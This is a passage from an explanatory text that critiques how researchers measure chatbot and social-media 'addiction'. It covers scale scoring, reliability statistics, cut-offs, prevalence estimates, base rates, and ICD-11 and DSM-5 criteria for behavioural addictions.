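The Generative AI Addiction Scale, published in July 2026, shows how much a total can hide. Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026), in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, developed it with 919 undergraduates. It has 18 items, each scored from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

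- five on salience;
- four on "excessive dependency", meaning heavy reliance on AI at the expense of one's own effort;
- four on mood modification;
- five on "functional impairment", which here includes loss of control.

Suppose one student strongly agrees with everything in the first three groups but strongly disagrees that AI has harmed her or that she has lost control. Her total is (13 × 5) + (5 × 1) = 70 out of 90. Another student strongly agrees with all five items on impairment and lost control, and strongly disagrees with the rest. His total is (5 × 5) + (13 × 1) = 38, which is below the 54 he would get for all-neutral answers. By their totals, she looks far more addicted than he does, although only he reports harm and lost control. Real students are rarely so extreme, because people who score high on one dimension tend to score higher on the others. But anyone using the scale to find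 students who need help should look at the impairment score on its own.

Isbulan and colleagues then gave the scale to another 803 undergraduates and found that daily users scored higher than less frequent users on every dimension. They interpret this as a link between frequent use and a tendency towards addiction. But frequency of use accounted for 7.4% of the variation in salience and only 1.8% of the variation in functional impairment. Daily users thought about AI more, as one would expect, but reported only slightly more harm.

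First-year students also scored lower than older students on excessive dependency. Isbulan and colleagues suggest this may be because assignments are more demanding in later years. If so, part of the "addiction" score measures workload.

### Why good statistics are not enough

Papers that introduce a scale usually report that it is reliable and that its items group together as expected. Both are worth checking, but neither shows that the scale measures addiction.

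The most common measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently people answer the items. If answers to all the items vary by the same amount, it is

α = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them. The Generative AI Addiction Scale has 18 items and an alpha of 0.90, which most researchers would consider very good. By this formula, the average correlation between items is only about 0.33. Five items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.71. A high alpha can therefore come from asking many loosely related questions, and general enthusiasm for AI could easily produce correlations of that size.

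Repeating a question also tends to raise alpha. The experts who reviewed the Generative AI Addiction Scale rejected an item about being unable to imagine life without constant access to AI tools because another item already described life without them as unbearable. They were right, although keeping both items would probably have made the scale look more reliable.

A factor analysis can show that certain items belong together, but researchers choose the name for each group. Chen and colleagues could have called their "uncontrollability" dimension "frequent and growing use", and the statistics would have been identical. On one common index, where 1 is a perfect fit, their model scored 0.92. The friend addiction questionnaire scored 0.94. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the result depends on the method of estimation.)

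To show that a scale measures addiction, researchers have to compare it with something outside the scale. Isbulan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't do this. Chen and colleagues compared their scale with a scale of social media addiction and found a correlation of 0.51. But the social media scale has one question for each of Griffiths's six components, which also shaped Chen and colleagues' scale, so some agreement was almost guaranteed. It would be more convincing if high scorers were the people who repeatedly broke limits they had set themselves, or whom a clinician judged to be impaired without knowing their scores.

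### People who call themselves dependent

Milton and colleagues compared dependence scales with people's own descriptions of themselves. The 290 participants were Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 of them agreed somewhat or strongly that they were dependent on AI. Yet these 74 mostly disagreed with the items on the scales. Their median answer was the lowest possible for having tried and failed to cut down, finding their use hard to control and losing sleep. One exception was the item about becoming fully absorbed when using a chatbot, on which their median was 3 out of 4, compared with 1 for the other participants.

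People who called themselves dependent also used AI more often, with a median of several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others. How dependent people felt correlated at 0.53 with frequency of use but at only 0.17 with the length of a typical session, and the median session length was the same in both groups.

Milton and colleagues contrast this with laws in some American states that require companion chatbots to warn users after three hours. They suggest policymakers should consider frequency too, though they don't think their findings justify changing the law yet. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so the study provides little evidence about the people those laws are meant to protect.

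The researchers think the scales miss something, and participants' written answers give this some support. One participant had relied completely on AI to pass a maths class. A programmer had noticed their coding skills fading, a loss that a scale based on addiction would largely miss. Another participant felt a need to consult a chatbot before making a decision, or to feel better when anxious. Most of these accounts describe instrumental dependence, and the last suggests emotional dependence as well.

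But this is a problem with the scales Milton and colleagues chose. AIDep-22, which they did not use, includes items about handing tasks over to AI and asking it for answers without thinking first. The young adults in the study might have scored higher on those items.

Another explanation is that "dependent" means something milder in everyday speech than it does in a clinic. The questionnaire may have encouraged the milder reading, because the researchers pointed out that people can be "dependent" on glasses to avoid suggesting that dependence is always bad. Participants only had to agree somewhat to count as dependent, and those who did were more positive about AI than the others. Their median answer was "strongly agree" when asked whether they used chatbots to make life easier. People who need glasses might give similar answers about their glasses, and an addiction scale shouldn't classify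 them as addicted.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The participants seem to have meant that they use AI constantly and would struggle without it. Most of them did not report losing control, so their low scores on questions about addiction were accurate. The mistake is to call such questions a measure of "dependence" and then expect them to identify everyone who describes themselves as dependent.

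A few people could still have a serious problem, because a median at the bottom of the scale means only that at least half the group gave the lowest answer. People who felt more dependent were also somewhat more likely to report difficulty controlling their use (a correlation of 0.34), so a minority of the 74 may have been describing something closer to addiction.

A researcher could test whether such people have lost control of their use, or need AI as others need glasses, by asking them to go without chatbots for a week. Those who need it like glasses would probably work more slowly and complain, but manage, while those who have lost control would be more likely to start using it again within days, despite wanting to hold out. The researcher would have to excuse participants from any work that required AI, because using it to meet a deadline could be mistaken for a loss of control.

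## Setting a cut-off and reading a prevalence figure

A questionnaire gives each person a score. To turn these scores into a claim such as "one in four teenagers is addicted to AI", researchers choose a *cut-off*, the lowest score at which a person counts as a case, and report the share of the sample that reaches it (the *prevalence*). Two teams could get identical answers to the same questions and still publish very different figures because one set a lower cut-off.

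### One scale, many cut-offs

The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale shows how much choice researchers have. It has six questions, one for each of Griffiths's components of addiction. Answers run from 1 ("very rarely") through 3 ("sometimes") to 5 ("very often"), so totals run from 6 to 30. According to *Examining the relationship between problematic social media use and caffeine use disorder*, the scale has no universally validated cut-off, and researchers have used at least these:

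- **17**, the average score of the students in *Prevalence and associated factors of ADHD symptoms among higher education students*, which the researchers used to divide them into high and low addiction.
- **18**, which the caffeine study used because it corresponds to an average answer of 3, the midpoint.
- **19**, which *Social media addiction* took from a study of about 6,000 Hungarian adolescents.
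- **24**, which *Risk Factors Associated With Social Media Addiction* took from a comparison with clinical diagnoses.
- **A count of symptoms.** *Social media addiction in five major mental disorders* used a "liberal" rule, which requires a 3 or more on at least four questions, and a "conservative" rule, which requires it on all six.

Three hypothetical people could each score 18 with different answers. The first answers "sometimes" to everything. The second is an enthusiast who very often thinks about social media, wants more of it and uses it to cheer herself up, but very rarely has the other symptoms. The third very often fails to cut down, feels bad without social media and lets it damage his studies, but very rarely has the enthusiast's symptoms.

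| Rule | "Sometimes" to everything | Enthusiast | Fails to cut down, and is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of at least 17 or 18 | Addicted | Addicted | Addicted |
| Total of at least 19 or 24 | Not addicted | Not addicted | Not addicted |
| At least 3 on four questions | Addicted | Not addicted | Not addicted |
| At least 3 on all six | Addicted | Not addicted | Not addicted |
| At least 4 on withdrawal, relapse and conflict | Not addicted | Not addicted | Addicted |

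Rules based on the total can't distinguish these people. The two symptom counts can, but they flag the person who answered "sometimes" to everything and miss the one with the most obvious problem. Only the last rule classifies all three correctly. It isn't one of the published rules above, but it follows from Charlton and Danforth's finding that some symptoms indicate addiction and others mostly indicate enthusiasm.

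### A rule that fixes the answer in advance

If a cut-off is set at a percentile of the sample, it fixes in advance the share of people who score above it. In *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers*, El-Sayed, Alsenany and colleagues (2025) gave 22 questions about AI use to 718 nursing researchers in Egypt and Saudi Arabia. They classed people with an average answer of 3.4 or more (out of 5) as "High Risk" and people below 2.2 as "Low Risk". They chose these cut-offs because they marked the top and bottom quarters of the sample.

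About 25% of the sample was therefore bound to be classed as high risk, even if nobody had a high score. If everyone had scored half a point lower, the cut-off would have fallen to 2.9, and a quarter would still have been above it.

El-Sayed and colleagues call the classification exploratory and the scale an assessment, not a diagnostic tool, and say a high score does not indicate clinical addiction. They also want later studies to test whether the thresholds predict anything outside the questionnaire. But they recommend the scale to academic leaders for screening, and a dean could easily read "High Risk" as a finding about a quarter of the staff.

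If another team applied the 3.4 cut-off to a new group, the share above it would no longer be fixed at 25%. That share would show how the new group's answers compare with those of the original nursing researchers, but not how many people in the group are addicted. The cut-off also needs checking before it is reused. In the half of the sample for which El-Sayed and colleagues report each question separately, the average answer was about 3.34. If a quarter of those people scored below 2.2 and another half below 3.4, the average couldn't exceed 3.5 even if everyone else had answered "always" to every question. An average of 3.34 would require a very odd pattern of scores, so the published numbers may contain an error.

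### The same people under different rules

In social media research, the rule for classifying someone as addicted can change the estimated prevalence several-fold. *Prevalence of social media addiction across 32 nations* (2021) combined 63 samples totalling 34,798 people. Studies that required every symptom found an average prevalence of 5%. The average was 13% for studies that used a cut-off for severe addiction or a strict count of symptoms, and 25% for those that used a moderate cut-off or a lenient count.

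The studies in that analysis also surveyed different people, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk (2022), in *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes*, avoided this problem by applying four rules to the same answers on the Bergen scale.

| Rule | 573 British adults | 474 American adults |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 on all six questions | 0.7% | 0.2% |
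| At least 4 on more than half | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| At least 3 on all six questions | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| At least 3 on more than half | 15.0% | 11.0% |

In the British sample, the number of addicts ranged from 4 to 86 without anyone changing an answer. (Papers often call a rule that requires every symptom *monothetic* and one that requires more than half *polythetic*.)

Cheng and colleagues recommend the most lenient of the four rules. They had no accepted diagnosis to compare it with, so they used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar answers. This produced a "high-risk" group of 11.9% in Britain and 9.1% in the United States, and the lenient rule picked out mostly the same people. But both classifications came from the same six answers, so the agreement doesn't show that either one identifies addiction. The American high-risk group's average scores for loss of control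 and for conflict with work or studies were not above the midpoint. Its members were more likely to have symptoms of depression and anxiety, but they could have had these for reasons other than addiction.

Researchers sometimes overlook the cut-off when they compare prevalence figures. In *A cross-sectional study on social media addiction and its association with sleep quality*, Yerpude, Jogdand and colleagues (2026) used a cut-off of 24 and classed 18.3% of 720 Indian students as addicted. They compare this with 76% of nursing students in an Indonesian study and 74.3% of medical students in a Ugandan one, and suggest that culture, academic demands and access to devices could explain the gap. They don't discuss whether the other studies used a lower cut-off. The average score in their own sample was 19.4, so roughly half of their students would have counted as addicted at a cut-off of 19.

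### Where 17% and 24% came from

In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice in 2022 and reported AI dependence in 17.14% in the spring and 24.19% in the autumn. Vasiliu repeats both figures in his review without giving the rule used to decide who counted as dependent.

The students rated five statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"), and Huang and colleagues counted anyone with an average above 2 as dependent. The midpoint of this scale is 2.5, so a student could lean towards disagreeing and still count as dependent. If 2 meant "disagree" and 3 meant "agree", as is usual, a student who disagreed with four statements and agreed with one would have averaged 2.2, which is above the cut-off.

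The results for each statement show how lenient the rule is.

| What students reported | Spring 2022 | Autumn 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling dependent on AI | 9.56% | 17.27% |
| Using AI excessively | 12.32% | 19.74% |
| Harm to studies or relationships | 9.35% | 14.08% |
| Withdrawal symptoms | 9.68% | 15.51% |
| Loss of control | 15.73% | 19.91% |
| **Counted as dependent** | **17.14%** | **24.19%** |

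In both surveys, more students counted as dependent than reported any single symptom. Addiction requires both loss of control and serious harm. In the spring survey, at most 9.35% of students could have reported both, and in the autumn survey, at most 14.08%. The true shares were probably lower, because some students who reported harm may not have reported loss of control.

Huang and colleagues did not check the cut-off against impairment. They showed that the five statements were statistically consistent with each other, but they did not interview students or compare their scores with school marks or teachers' reports. They do call the dependence "subjective" and conclude that panic about it is unnecessary for now.

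The figures also say little about today's chatbots. The first survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the definition of AI given to students included voice assistants such as Siri. (The definition quoted in the paper also mentions ChatGPT, which is puzzling given the dates.)

Both surveys used the same rule, so the rise between them is more informative than either figure alone, but the percentages make it look dramatic. The average answer rose from 1.52 to 1.70, or about 0.3 standard deviations, while the number of "dependent" students rose by 41%. Many students probably started just below the cut-off, so a small change in their answers was enough to move them above it.

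### When most of the people flagged are not cases

The best way to set a cut-off is to compare scores with a clinical interview. Clinicians interview people without knowing their scores and decide who has the problem. Researchers then calculate, for each possible cut-off, what share of people with the problem it would identify (its *sensitivity*) and what share of the others it would rule out (its *specificity*). The result depends on the clinicians' criteria, which is a problem for social media and chatbots because there is no accepted diagnosis for either.

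Even a cut-off that does well in this comparison can give a misleading prevalence. Suppose researchers give 10,000 chatbot users a questionnaire that correctly classifies 80% of people who are addicted and 85% of people who are not, and that 2% of these users are addicted.

| | Addicted | Not addicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 1,470 | 1,630 |
| Cleared | 40 | 8,330 | 8,370 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

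The questionnaire flags 16.3% of users, about eight times the true rate of addiction. Only 160 of the 1,630 people it flags, or about 10%, are addicted. It wrongly flags only 15% of healthy users, but there are 49 times as many of them as there are addicted users. If nobody were addicted, it would still flag 15% of users.

The same questionnaire would perform much better in a clinic where half the patients were addicted, because 84% of the people it flagged would be real cases. A cut-off that works well for people seeking help may therefore work poorly in a survey of the general public.

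Researchers who know how accurate a test is can correct for its errors:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example, this gives (0.163 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.02, or 2%. If Huang and colleagues' test had been equally accurate, their 17.14% would have corresponded to a true rate of about 3.3%. We can't treat this as an estimate, because nobody has measured how accurate their test was, but it shows how far a reported rate could be from the true one.

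The correction is also very sensitive to small errors in specificity when the problem is rare. If the specificity in the example were 84% instead of 85%, the estimated true rate would be 0.5%. If it were 86%, the estimate would be 3.5%. To measure specificity to within one percentage point, researchers would have to interview about 4,900 people who weren't addicted. They are therefore unlikely to learn from a questionnaire alone whether a rare problem affects one user in 200 or one in 30. They would do better to interview a random sample of the people it flags and another of those it clears.

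### Why hours of use don't work as a cut-off

People are bad at estimating their hours of use, so self-reported hours are less objective than they may seem when compared with questions about feelings. *Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use*, a meta-analysis by Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), combined studies that had both people's estimates and records from their devices. The two correlated at only 0.38, so differences in recorded use accounted for about 14% of the variation in self-reports. In 49 comparisons of group averages, the self-reported average was within 5% of the recorded one only three times. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers can't correct self-reports by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

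Device records can also be wrong, for example by counting an app running in the background as use. But Parry and colleagues think they are generally more accurate than people's memories, and recommend them for almost all research on how much people use media.

Scores for problematic use had an even weaker link with recorded use, a correlation of 0.25, so neither can stand in for the other.

Relying on people's own estimates of their use can also make its link to addiction look stronger than it is. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared 495 adolescents' reports with records from their phones. Social media addiction scores were more closely related to the time adolescents reported (a coefficient of 0.15) than to the time their phones recorded (0.06). One possible reason is that adolescents who worry about their use give higher answers to questions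 about both time and addiction.

Researchers studying chatbots can avoid some of these problems because chatbot companies have records of use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked users' survey answers to their conversations, partly because the answers might reflect how people saw themselves more than what they did.

A limit borrowed from social media could also miss nearly every chatbot user in some groups. In the randomised trial *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), participants used the chatbot for an average of about four to six minutes a day, depending on the version. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. By contrast, seven researchers whom El-Sayed and colleagues interviewed reported using AI for about three hours a day for tasks such as analysing data and reviewing literature.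 Most thought it made them more productive.

Even perfect records would not make hours a good test for addiction. If we called anyone who used a chatbot for more than three hours a day addicted, we would include the contented programmer, who uses AI for eight hours at work. We would miss the patient Vasiliu describes, who spent only about two hours a day with his virtual lovers, although his sleep and work were suffering. Lowering the limit to one hour would include him, but it would also add many more people like the programmer. No number of hours can separate the two groups, because addiction depends on whether people can stop and what the use does to their lives.

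A limit on hours can still define overuse. Usage records could also provide evidence about loss of control, for example by showing how often people continue past a limit they set for themselves.

### Questions to ask about a prevalence figure

1. What did people have to report to count as a case? If they could qualify without reporting both loss of control and serious harm, the figure is not a prevalence of addiction.
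2. Why did the researchers choose that cut-off, and did they choose it before they saw the results? A cut-off taken from the sample's own average or top quarter largely determines the prevalence.
3. How much would the figure change under another reasonable rule? Researchers can make this easy to answer by publishing the full distribution of scores.
4. Has anyone compared the cut-off with clinical interviews, and were the people interviewed similar to those in the survey? If so, ask how many people it would flag if nobody had the problem.
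5. Whom does the percentage describe? *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a survey of 1,004 Chinese students in which 45.8% used chatbots and 8.3% reported "heavy dependence". If the 8.3% refers to all the students, it amounts to about 18% of those who used chatbots.
6. Who was able to take part? El-Sayed and colleagues accepted only researchers who used AI at least three times a week, so their results can't tell us how common a problem is among researchers in general.
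7. How many people reported serious harm? Some papers give the answers to each question separately, and this number is often more useful than the headline figure.

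## The evidence needed before heavy use is called a disorder

A high score on a questionnaire doesn't show that someone has a disorder. Psychiatrists have argued for years about what evidence would show it for gaming, and chatbot researchers can use much of that work. The WHO has already decided that gaming disorder exists, though some researchers dispute this, so a clinician only has to decide whether a particular patient has it. But nobody has made that decision for chatbots, so researchers also have to show that a disorder exists.

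### What the WHO requires for gaming disorder

In ICD-11, a person has gaming disorder only if they show all three of these features:

- *Impaired control* over gaming, such as when they start, how long they play or whether they can stop.
- *Increasing priority*, so that gaming comes before other interests and daily activities.
- *Continuation despite harm*, meaning that they keep playing, or play more, although it has had bad consequences.

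The WHO's wording, reproduced in Coding Ahead's *Disorders Due To Addictive Behaviours*, also requires marked distress or significant impairment in family life, education, work or another important area. The pattern should normally have lasted at least 12 months, but a clinician can accept a shorter period if the person meets every other requirement and the symptoms are severe.

The phrase "marked distress or" makes the diagnosis somewhat broader. *Which conditions should be considered as disorders* (Brand, Rumpf and colleagues, 2020) described the 2019 version as requiring significant impairment, without mentioning distress as an alternative. Under the current wording, a gamer who is deeply distressed by his lack of control could qualify even if he does well at work and at home.

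These requirements don't set a number of hours. The WHO's *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* (2024), the manual for clinicians, advises against diagnosing someone just because they play every day or for long stretches. A good reason for long hours doesn't rule out the disorder either. Some online games need many players to cooperate on complex tasks, and team-mates may keep each other playing. According to WHO notes reproduced by RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners, such a player can still have gaming disorder if they meet all the requirements. Similarly, the contented programmer spends eight hours a day with AI because of her job, but she could still have a disorder if she lost control and came to serious harm.

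ICD-11 has a separate category, *hazardous gaming*, for people whose gaming appreciably raises the risk of harm to themselves or others. The risk can come from the time they spend, what they neglect or the situations in which they play (Find-A-Code, *QE22 Hazardous gaming*). A lorry driver who plays until three in the morning before early shifts might fit, even if he has never had an accident and stops easily on holiday. The WHO lists this category among factors that affect health, outside its chapter on mental disorders, so a doctor can record the danger and give advice without diagnosing a disorder. ICD-11 has no equivalent for chatbots, although such a category would suit a driver who spends half the night talking to one.

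### Five symptoms out of nine

In 2013, DSM-5 instead listed "Internet gaming disorder" as a condition for further study, and proposed diagnosing it in people with at least five of nine symptoms within 12 months. The table applies these symptoms to two invented gamers, a schoolboy who plays in a team and a cook who has lost his job.

| Proposed DSM-5 symptom | Matching ICD-11 requirement | Schoolboy | Cook |
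|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks about games much of the time | None | Yes | No |
| Feels irritable, anxious or sad when unable to play | None | Yes | No |
| Needs to play for longer and longer | None | Yes | No |
| Has tried to cut down and failed | Impaired control | No | Yes |
| Has lost interest in other hobbies | Increasing priority | No | Yes |
| Keeps playing despite knowing the problems it causes | Continuation despite harm | No | Yes |
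| Has lied about how much he plays | None | Yes | No |
| Plays to escape a bad mood | None | Yes | No |
| Has risked or lost a relationship, job or education | Significant impairment | No | Yes |

The schoolboy's five symptoms meet the DSM-5 threshold, but he has none of the features that ICD-11 requires, because he stops when exams approach, gets good marks and still sees his friends. The cook could meet every ICD-11 requirement, but he has only four of the nine DSM-5 symptoms, one short of the threshold.

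A careful clinician might still decide that the schoolboy has no disorder, because the DSM-5 proposal says the symptoms should indicate clinically significant impairment or distress. A survey that only counts symptoms would classify him as having one. The cook is less realistic, because a man who has lost his job over gaming probably also thinks about games a lot. In practice, ICD-11 should identify fewer people than the DSM-5 proposal, although it would miss fewer people like the cook.

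The DSM-5 rule is looser because all the symptoms count equally. There are 256 ways to have at least five of the nine symptoms, and 93 of them involve no failed attempt to cut down. Only 31 include all four of the cook's symptoms. Some combinations are much more common than others, so these counts don't measure how many patients fall into each group. The expert panel that Castro-Calvo and colleagues surveyed gave little weight to tolerance, escape from bad moods and lying about gaming, according to Flayelle, Schimmenti and colleagues in *The pitfalls of recycling substance-use disorder criteria to diagnose behavioral addictions*.

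### How to find an addiction to anything

ICD-11 also has a category for "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours". A clinician could in principle use it for chatbot use, because the WHO doesn't list the behaviours it covers or give criteria for adding one. It therefore matters how researchers decide that a new behaviour is addictive.

Billieux, Schimmenti and colleagues (2015), in *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?*, argued that a common way of doing this could produce an unlimited list of addictions. They called it the *confirmatory approach*. Flayelle and colleagues describe its three steps:

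1. Researchers see people doing something a great deal, with a few signs that resemble addiction, and assume that it is one.
2. They write a questionnaire by rewording the criteria for substance addiction.
3. They survey people to see whether high scorers also have known risk factors for substance addiction. If so, they conclude that the behaviour needs clinical attention.

The survey is a weak test of the assumption. People who are depressed or impulsive tend to report more problems of many kinds, so a questionnaire about almost any problem is likely to find a correlation with depression. That correlation can't show that the problem is an addiction. Researchers have proposed addictions to studying, dancing, tanning, taking selfies and being in love.

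The people surveyed may not do the activity much. One team validated a scale for addiction to *mukhbang*, broadcasts in which someone eats large amounts of food while chatting with viewers. 43.2% of participants said they didn't watch it daily and another 41.9% watched for less than an hour a day, leaving about 15% who could have watched for an hour or more. The scale therefore can't have mainly measured the experience of people who had lost control of their viewing.

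A recent screening tool shows how easily the method extends to new behaviours. In *Development and validation of screening tool for excessive and problematic use*, Balhara, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote questions with a blank for the name of the behaviour. They tested the tool on 112 Indian college students, mainly for gaming, gambling, social media, shopping, streaming and pornography. Four students also named other uses, including tracking investments and developing a website.

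The tool's questions are better than many because they follow ICD-11 and directly cover control, harm and impairment. But the researchers checked most sections of the tool against a gaming questionnaire in which they had replaced "gaming" with the other behaviours. Two questionnaires about the same behaviour can agree even if that behaviour isn't addictive.

Chatbot research has developed in much the same way. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, found at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on criteria for substance use disorder. A year later, Vasiliu counted at least seven instruments for problematic chatbot use and warned that researchers may be inferring addiction from questions written on the assumption that it exists.

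Mark Griffiths, whose components model supplied many of these questions, has defended the use of substance criteria. In *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities* (2017), he argues that different behaviours are addictions because of the features they share, and that a behaviour without those features should be called something else. He also says that most published prevalence figures are probably too high, because researchers set cut-offs that people can reach without having all six components.

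The word "addiction" has to mean something common to its different forms, and a rule requiring all six components of addiction would prevent many of the worst results. But the rule wouldn't be enough, because some of the nose-spray users whom Lakatos and colleagues interviewed would meet all six even if they used the spray only to breathe. Resemblance to drug addiction is a reason to investigate a behaviour further, but the confirmatory approach treats it as sufficient evidence.

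### A definition with four exclusions

Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and colleagues (2017), in *How can we conceptualize behavioral addiction without pathologizing common behaviors*, tried to set a stricter standard that starts from harm. Under their definition, a behavioural addiction is a repeated behaviour that causes significant impairment or distress and persists over time. They then excluded four kinds of case, which Griffiths lists in his reply:

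1. **Another disorder explains the behaviour better.** If someone talks to a chatbot all night during a manic episode, the mania is the thing to treat.
2. **The harm comes from a willing choice.** The original example is high-level sport, which can damage an athlete's body and social life. A novelist who neglects her friends to finish a book with AI would be similar.
3. **The person is intensely involved but not significantly impaired or distressed.** The contented programmer belongs here.
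4. **The behaviour is a way of coping.** Someone who talks to a chatbot because he is lonely would not count, however much he did it.

The exclusion for coping is the hardest to defend. Many people with alcohol addiction drink to cope with anxiety or grief, and they are still considered addicted. Griffiths argued that if clinicians applied the same exclusions to drugs and alcohol, very few users would qualify as addicted. Two other commentaries objected to the exclusion for coping.

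Applied to chatbots, the original rule would have excluded many of the people researchers worry about most. For example, a man might start nightly role-play with a chatbot because he is depressed, then lose sleep, try ten times to stop, and lose his job. The rule would still exclude him because depression led him to start.

The proposers largely conceded the point in *Behavioural addiction open definition 2.0* (Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues, 2017), which narrowed the exclusion to a "temporary coping strategy as an expected response to common stressors or losses". The exclusion would still cover a widow who talks to a chatbot every evening for three months after her husband's death. It might no longer apply if she were still doing so three years later, couldn't stop and had lost touch with her children.

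The new version is much more reasonable, but it adds little to the definition, which already requires the behaviour to persist. Its main use is to remind clinicians that a few bad months after a loss are not an addiction. The proposers also don't say how long "temporary" lasts, so two clinicians could disagree about the widow after a year.

They kept the exclusion for willing choice despite Griffiths's objection that nearly everyone starts drinking or gambling willingly. They replied that once a behaviour becomes a problem, the person has lost control and is no longer choosing it. That reply makes the exclusion a test of impaired control, which the definition otherwise leaves rather vague. It would be simpler to ask about control directly, as ICD-11 does.

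The exclusion for other disorders, the last of the four, is probably the most useful. Having another disorder can't be enough to exclude someone because, according to the WHO notes in RACGP, gaming disorder often occurs with depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The clinician has to judge whether the other condition accounts for the behaviour. It helps to know which came first, and whether the heavy use continues when the other condition improves.

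A case described by Flayelle and colleagues shows how heavy phone use can be mistaken for addiction. A young woman used her mobile phone uncontrollably, which damaged her work and social life. She was repeatedly trying to reach her boyfriend for reassurance when she was distressed. Her clinicians argued that treatment aimed at phone use would have suited her badly, and that she needed help with her emotions and her dependence on the relationship.

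The other patient was a man whose use of online pornography met nearly all the adapted criteria for sex addiction. Much of his anxiety and depression had begun earlier, and he had suffered abuse as a child. He improved with therapy that included work on his memories of the abuse. A questionnaire about phones or pornography would have classed both patients as addicts without revealing the reason for their behaviour, though two cases can't show how often this happens.

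### Three conditions for admitting a new addiction

Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues' definition helps to decide whether a person is addicted. Brand and colleagues ask when there is enough research to treat a whole behaviour as potentially addictive. They want clinicians to apply the ICD-11 requirements to each patient, and they propose three further conditions for the research:

- **Clinical relevance.** Several studies, including some of people seeking treatment, show that the behaviour causes impairment serious enough to justify treatment. The problems must come from this behaviour and not from another disorder or a wider set of habits.
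- **Theoretical fit.** Theories of addiction explain the behaviour better than the alternatives do. Otherwise it might be an impulse-control disorder or an obsessive-compulsive disorder.
- **Shared mechanisms.** Studies using different methods, by different research groups, find the same processes as in other addictions, such as strong reactions to reminders of the activity.

They say that very few studies, such as ones using a new questionnaire, are not enough. This would rule out most disorders proposed using the confirmatory approach.

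The conditions are less strict in practice than they sound. Brand and colleagues applied them to pornography, shopping and social networks, and concluded that all three might fit the ICD-11 category for other addictive behaviours, though they acknowledged that impairment from social network use was less well documented than impairment from other behavioural addictions. Critics of overdiagnosis might reasonably ask why social network use was judged to meet the conditions.

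These standards also come from overlapping groups of researchers. The psychologist Joël Billieux co-wrote the 2015 critique, the 2017 definition, the paper by Brand and colleagues and the critique of "ChatGPT addiction". The arguments may still be good, but agreement among these papers is not independent confirmation. Gullo, Wood and Saunders share the concern about treating normal problems of living as illness, but add that recognising a new addiction can benefit public health if treatment improves people's lives.

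### What the evidence on chatbots shows

Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues concluded in early 2025 that chatbot research did not meet such standards, because existing studies lacked the convincing evidence they required of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment. Their title goes further than their argument by saying that people are not becoming addicted. The lack of good evidence shows only that nobody had established chatbot addiction. Researchers have published much more since then, so each requirement needs checking again.

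The best evidence of negative consequences would show that chatbot use made people's lives worse. Researchers have mostly found correlations. In a survey of 2,602 ChatGPT users in Vietnam, described by Vasiliu, people who reported more compulsive use also reported more anxiety, burnout and disturbed sleep. Compulsive use could have caused these problems, or anxious people who couldn't sleep could have turned to ChatGPT at night.

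To show **impaired control**, researchers need to find people who have seriously tried to limit their use and repeatedly failed. In the survey of 248 students in Zimbabwe, 65.8% reported failed attempts to cut down. Vasiliu's summary doesn't make clear whether that is a percentage of all the students or only of the third with "addictive patterns". If it covers all the students, at least half of those who had failed to cut down were not classed as addicted. If it covers only the smaller group, about 53 students in that group had failed, or roughly one in five of the whole sample.

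Both figures are worth following up, but a student who once meant to write an essay without AI and used it anyway could truthfully report a failed attempt. Clinical interviews could establish how hard people had tried and what happened.

**Psychological distress.** For a diagnosis, the distress should come from the pattern of use. The Replika users' distress came instead from losing access to a companion. Many users are also distressed before they start. One study that followed adolescents over time found that anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, but not the reverse.

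**Functional impairment.** A convincing study would document lost jobs, failed courses, neglected children or serious sleep loss, preferably with records or reports from other people. Surveys usually rely on one or two questions about harm. UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes the study of online forums that distinguished three types of chatbot addiction. That study, presented at a conference in 2026, reports addictive patterns of use that affect people's daily lives. Forum posts can reveal problems that a questionnaire wouldn't ask about, and they make it harder to claim that nobody is impaired. But people who post about chatbot addiction are not typical users, and researchers can't examine them or check for other problems in their lives.

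Case reports can supply some of the evidence that forum posts lack, because a clinician has met the patient. The most detailed one in Vasiliu's review, about the man with five virtual lovers, is good evidence that heavy chatbot use can accompany real impairment. He also reported rumination and considerable stress, and had no history of addiction.

The case is weaker evidence of a disorder of chatbot use. He kept up the role-play while it was affecting him, which fits continuation despite harm. But the summary reports no attempt to stop and doesn't show that the pattern had lasted 12 months. Before he used the chatbot, he was already depressed and already admired the idol on whom he based all five characters. Infatuation may therefore explain the case better than addiction does. He resembles the young woman with the phone, whose problem was also a relationship. The solution also fits infatuation,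 since he changed who the characters were and kept using the chatbot.

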